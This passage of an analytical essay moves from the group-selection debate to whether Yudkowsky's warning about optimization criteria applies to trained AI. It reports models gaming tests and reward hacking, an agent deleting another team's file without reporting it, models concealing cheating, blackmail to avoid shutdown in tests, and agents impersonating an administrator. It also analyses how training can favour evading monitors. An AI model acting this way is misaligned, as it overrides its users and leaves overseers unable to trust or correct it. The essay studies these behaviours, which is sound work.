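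Yudkowsky also writes that observation settled the dispute because the predators turned out not to restrain their breeding, which is too simple, at least for birds. Many birds do lay fewer eggs than they could, and Lack and Williams accepted and explained this. A commenter, Caledonian, made a similar point about rabbits, which reabsorb their fetuses under stress. Yudkowsky replied, citing Williams, that an animal sacrifices nothing if it delays breeding to raise more young over its lifetime. An addendum to the essay likewise grants that selection among individuals can favour four big eggs over eight small ones.

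That concession makes the biologists' error look more like the one Williams described, in which people see something real but misidentify its beneficiary. Wishful thinking may still explain why they were slow to look for another one.

### If group selection sometimes works

Barkley Rosser, an economist who edited the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, commented that Yudkowsky was behind the literature. Rosser agreed that Williams had been right about Wynne-Edwards, who did not know the conditions under which group selection can prevail. But he said that the geneticist James Crow had published equations for those conditions as early as 1953, and that the mathematical geneticists had defended selection at several levels in a 2004 special issue of Rosser's journal. He added that opinions in the issue still differed sharply.

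Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematician could deny group selection in principle, since the equations are true by definition and experimenters can produce it in a laboratory. What matters is whether it is negligible in nature or strong enough that biologists must routinely allow for it. He called it controversial, "to put it mildly", to claim that group selection is strong and lasting enough to build complex adaptations in which animals give up much of their own reproduction. He limited this claim to cases without enforcement, without evolved boundaries such as cell walls, and without the genetic identity that unites the cells of a body.

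Enforcement matters because it can make restraint benefit the individual. Suppose that an animal which ignores a limit on breeding has 5% more young, but that its neighbours catch 30% of such animals and destroy a fifth of their broods. A cheat then averages 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 times as many young as an animal that keeps to the limit, so selection among individuals favours keeping to it. A biologist would still have to explain why the neighbours go to the trouble. Yudkowsky had already written in the essay that such mechanisms change the problem entirely, so his answer to Rosser didn't change his position. But this exception makes his claim much narrower than a reader of the fox story might suppose. Marín and colleagues' finding that selection on groups is often about as strong as selection on individuals contradicts the idea that group selection is negligible, but it doesn't show that group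 selection builds complex adaptations.

Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, objected in 2010 that the simulation Yudkowsky cited leaves out group selection altogether, because it keeps every group at a fixed size and never lets one die out. A commenter replied that group selection requires only that some groups contribute more than others to the next generation. The reply seems right, since altruists can gain overall even if no group dies. Goetz made a better point when he argued that the benefits of cooperation don't always add up evenly. A formidable Greek phalanx becomes nearly useless if one soldier in a hundred runs. The condition *C*/*B* < F_ST, at least in its simple form, assumes that each extra altruist adds the same benefit, so it can mislead where cooperation is all or nothing.

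Goetz's main evidence was a study of 998 species in the nightshade family by Emma Goldberg and colleagues. Many of these plants cannot fertilize themselves. A mutant that can do so has a large advantage, because it passes on two sets of its genes in each seed it fertilizes itself and can still pollinate its neighbours. Species in this family often lose the barrier to self-fertilization and never regain it, yet after some 36 million years many still have it. Self-fertilizing species form new species faster but die out much faster. Let *r*₁ be the net rate at which species with the barrier multiply, *r*₂ the rate for species without it, and *q* the rate at which species lose it. The barrier survives in the family if

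*r*₁ > *r*₂ + *q*,

and the share of species that have it settles at 1 − *q*/(*r*₁ − *r*₂). If, to invent some figures, *r*₁ is 10% per million years, *r*₂ is 2% and *q* is 4%, half the species will keep it.

Commenters objected that this is selection among species, which do not interbreed, whereas neighbouring groups of foxes exchange members and so remain alike. Goetz answered that Williams and Dawkins had both counted species as groups. Whichever usage is right, the nightshades show that selection among species can preserve a trait that individuals would do better without. But the barrier is a complicated mechanism involving several genes. It must first have spread within some species, and differences in survival between species cannot explain that. The study therefore does not refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim, which was about how such mechanisms are built.

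Goetz still considered *The Tragedy* valuable because he took its main point to be that mathematics takes precedence over wishes. That point holds whether or not group selection works. When groups are selected, the result depends on what they are selected for, and people may not like it. Muir's hens became peaceful because fighting lowered the egg count. Another commenter recalled the biologist Robert Trivers's warning that strong selection between human groups would probably produce hostility to outsiders.

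### Good outcomes without design

Williams rejected adaptations for the good of the group, but he expected groups to benefit often from what their members do for themselves. In his example, a herd of fast deer is safer from wolves, although the herd's safety is not itself an adaptation. So a process that is not aimed at what people want will not necessarily have a bad outcome. Yudkowsky's argument removes a reason to expect a good outcome, but predicting harm requires further premises.

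His figure of 1 in 1,024 can serve as such a premise only if the process is unrelated to the outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved more than once because natural selection led to it. For the deer, the wolves link what selection favours to what would be good for the herd. There is no such link for the old elephants, because a painless death would need machinery that no selection maintains.

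Yudkowsky accepted that such links exist. When a commenter asked why companies that care only about profit often produce things people like, he agreed that the reason involves customers' preferences, which reach the companies as demand. He also said his rule against starting from what one wants applies to outcomes one does not control, and he treated partial control as an intermediate case.

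## Does the warning hold for AI systems trained by people?

Developers have only partial control over the behaviour of an AI system they train. They choose how to score a model's behaviour, and a program then makes many small changes to the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the score. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Applied to training, Yudkowsky's warning is that the process favours whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from the behaviour developers pictured when they chose the scoring method.

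OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an early example from a boat-racing video game. The developers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet the agent outscored human players by about 20% on average. AI researchers call this reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes it as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way.

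In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a different argument, based on human evolution, that is easily confused with this one. Natural selection favoured genes that spread well, yet people do not set out to spread their genes. They still have the taste for sweetness that Williams described, and they have invented sweeteners that contain no nourishment. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI may likewise end up pursuing things that were merely correlated with high scores in training, and that nobody can predict what those things will be.

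The boat did exactly what its score rewarded, so it is not an example of this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model could behave just as its developers hoped throughout training and still pursue something else when circumstances change. So reward hacking is good evidence for the warning about criteria but much weaker evidence for the argument from genetic fitness.

### How often models cheat

The security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 20 current models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports how often each model cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file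 that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

A warning that applies equally to all these models cannot explain a nearly eightyfold difference in how often they cheated. Much of that difference probably comes from how developers trained them. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. These figures are rough (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the uncertainty is small compared with the differences across all the models.

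The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and the institute concludes that training methods substantially affect the rate. Developers can expect from Yudkowsky's warning that a model will sometimes meet a criterion in unwanted ways, but they can't predict from it whether this will happen in one run in a hundred or in more than half, which is most of what anyone choosing a model needs to know.

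The cheats are also easier for people to imagine than Yudkowsky's biological examples. His hungry tribe never thinks of eating the neighbours' children, but any careless contractor might think of deleting somebody else's file. When a system takes such an option, its developers can't blame the limits of human imagination. Either they failed to rule it out or they could not enforce the rule.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions became stricter, with lists of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more when warned, and cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

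Penalties during training have a similar weakness. Suppose that a forbidden shortcut raises a model's expected reward by *G*, and that a monitor catches the shortcut with probability *d* and deducts a penalty *P*. The shortcut pays whenever

*G* > *d* × *P*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 0.3 and *P* is 2. If the monitor catches the shortcut 20% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.4, which is more than *G*, so training discourages the shortcut. If the monitor catches a subtler version only 10% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.2, so training favours that version. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses such incentives and argues that more training can make a model better at evading the monitor, and so less safe.

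Hu and colleagues try to avoid this by confining whatever the model learns from a detected cheat to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training, instead of penalizing the cheat. In small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent cheats that the monitors missed. It is unknown whether the method works in large models.

### Does training resemble evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks developers should learn almost nothing from evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) mainly answers a forecast that AI abilities would leap ahead, as human abilities did once people had culture. But he makes much the same case against the argument from genetic fitness.

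Evolution adjusts genes, not what an animal learns. The genes build a brain with certain rewards, such as a liking for sweet food. The brain learns from those rewards throughout life, and what it learns is lost at death unless culture passes some of it on. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years evolution needs for one. If somebody learns to prefer candy to fruit, evolution does not correct that preference. AI developers, by contrast, directly adjust the network that will act, and they can adjust it again when they see it going wrong.

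Pope also rejects the usual comparison between ancestral and modern humans, in which evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another. Because a modern person's brain learned in the modern world, Pope counts ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. On this view, a difference in their behaviour does not show how a single trained model will act in new circumstances.

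Both points are strong reasons not to infer from the human case that AI training will fail almost completely. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers cannot write a goal into a model either. Developers score behaviour, and several different goals could produce the same behaviour throughout training. The reply is sound, but the argument then rests on a fact about training, which researchers can investigate in models, and evolution serves only as an illustration.

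Reward hacking survives Pope's objection untouched. Nobody needs an analogy with evolution to establish it, because developers observe it in the systems themselves.

### Breeders and their animals

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems in a literal sense. As Boudry and Friederich summarize his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine*, AI systems differ from one another, some do better than others, and people keep and copy features of the successful ones. That meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish and domineering systems, because altruism evolves only under special conditions that he thinks advanced AI is unlikely to meet.

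Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy those minimal conditions, but they think domestication is a better comparison. People decide which animals breed and can select for docility. Engineers also foresee some of the effects of a change, make large planned leaps, and borrow ideas from rival systems, which makes AI development even less like the blind selection that shaped wolves. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if superintelligent systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

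Domestication is the better comparison, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Muir chose every bird that bred, yet his hens bullied one another until he changed what he selected for. Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies to selective breeding as well as to natural selection.

Breeders can notice the bullying and change the criterion, but this works only for faults they can see. Asking a model about its faults does not reliably reveal them. When AISI questioned models that had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

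Some behaviour may also spread among AI systems without anybody selecting it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen no one's work. Labelling a cheat as rejected did little to stop agents from copying it, and most still did. This is imitation rather than inheritance, because the underlying models do not change.

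### What models learn from human text

Yudkowsky's answer about profit-seeking companies implies that human expectations are a guide to a process only if something causally links the process to what people expect. Customers' demand provides that link for companies.

Language models have such a link. Developers first train them to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, and then train them on tasks. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because the company expects this training to lead Claude to draw on human concepts by default when it reasons.

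Experiments support the link. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of conversation, with no practice in acting on their own. The researchers think that in the tests the models fell back on how their training text portrayed AIs. That portrayal most likely came from science fiction stories, many of which show AIs behaving badly.

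To check this, they trained a model on new stories in which AIs behave well. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

By Yudkowsky's own test, then, people have a reason to expect human-like behaviour from language models that they never had for evolution. But the models learn from what people write, and people write about villains too. Expecting a model to resemble the characters in its training text is therefore reasonable grounds for the anthropomorphism in "anthropomorphic optimism", but the optimism still needs evidence. Later training for reward can also pull a model away from what it learned from text, as Baum argues.

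### Do intended values carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI was more likely to reason about its ethics and values reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

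A training set one twenty-eighth of that size did equally well, although the AI in it faced no temptation and only advised users who were facing ethical dilemmas. Pope had expected that training a model to act a certain way would mainly make it act similarly in similar circumstances. Training on plain refusals had less effect than that suggests, and training on the advice also changed how the model acted in circumstances unlike the training examples.

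The warning about criteria applies to safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Anthropic had selected for a low score on the test and got it, but did not get the general good conduct that the test was supposed to measure.

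Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is gloomier overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model its developers' intended values, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues reported which of many kinds of training data worked best on older models, whereas Lindsey describes how such training often turns out. Encouragingly, the improvements that Kutasov and colleagues found survived later reinforcement learning (training by reward). But in a study that used AI agents to repair alignment failures, Anthropic concedes that evaluations of this kind are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. New failures also keep appearing.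 *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Intended values can carry over to new situations, but developers cannot yet rely on this.

### Does parsimony restrain pessimists too?

Williams held that biologists should not infer a function from a benefit, and a similar rule would stop people from concluding that an AI system has a hidden goal because it causes harm. None of these writers on AI applies Williams's rule to models by name, so this use of it is an extension.

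The nearest thing to the warning is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), in which Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming here means the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. In their view, the ape researchers read human traits into their animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were testing. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

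The complaint about anecdotes is weaker now than it was in 2025. Gray Swan repeats its runs, Kouremetis compared different instructions on the same tasks, and Vaid registered the experiments in advance. But all of them measured cheating, and a model can cheat without having a lasting goal. AISI's use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive, and AISI says some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

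An investigator who followed Williams would credit a model with no more than its behaviour requires. Saying that a model misread a rule assumes less than saying it learned a habit of taking shortcuts, which in turn assumes less than saying it has a secret plan that continues from one task to the next. AISI found cases in which a model considered, in its written reasoning, whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Misunderstanding explains those cases poorly, but a habit of taking shortcuts explains them well enough. A plan would become the better explanation if, for example, the model followed the rules only when it could detect a monitor and gave up rewards in one task to gain something in another.

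An incident from 2026 shows what evidence of design might look like. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. The agents made an account whose name matched an administrator's except for one letter, a Cyrillic е that looks nearly identical to the Latin one.

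That substitution has no obvious use except to make one name pass for another. It is the kind of feature Williams wanted to see in earthworms, one that only the proposed function explains. So it is good evidence that the agents were impersonating the administrator, but not that they were seeking power over people. Nobody knows why they did it, and they may only have been trying to succeed at their tasks.

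Optimists also need evidence. Good behavior in every test does not show that a model holds its developers' values, just as the safety of Williams's herd does not show that deer run fast for the herd's sake.

The rule has limits here. On Sober's analysis, preferring the simpler explanation is only as justified as the background belief that it is usually true, and nobody knows how common hidden goals are among trained models. Mistakes also have different consequences. A biologist who wrongly doubts that musk oxen defend their herd does the herd no harm, but a company that waits for proof of a hidden goal before restricting a model may get that proof too late. The company can reasonably guard against a hidden goal before it has enough evidence to conclude that the model has one.
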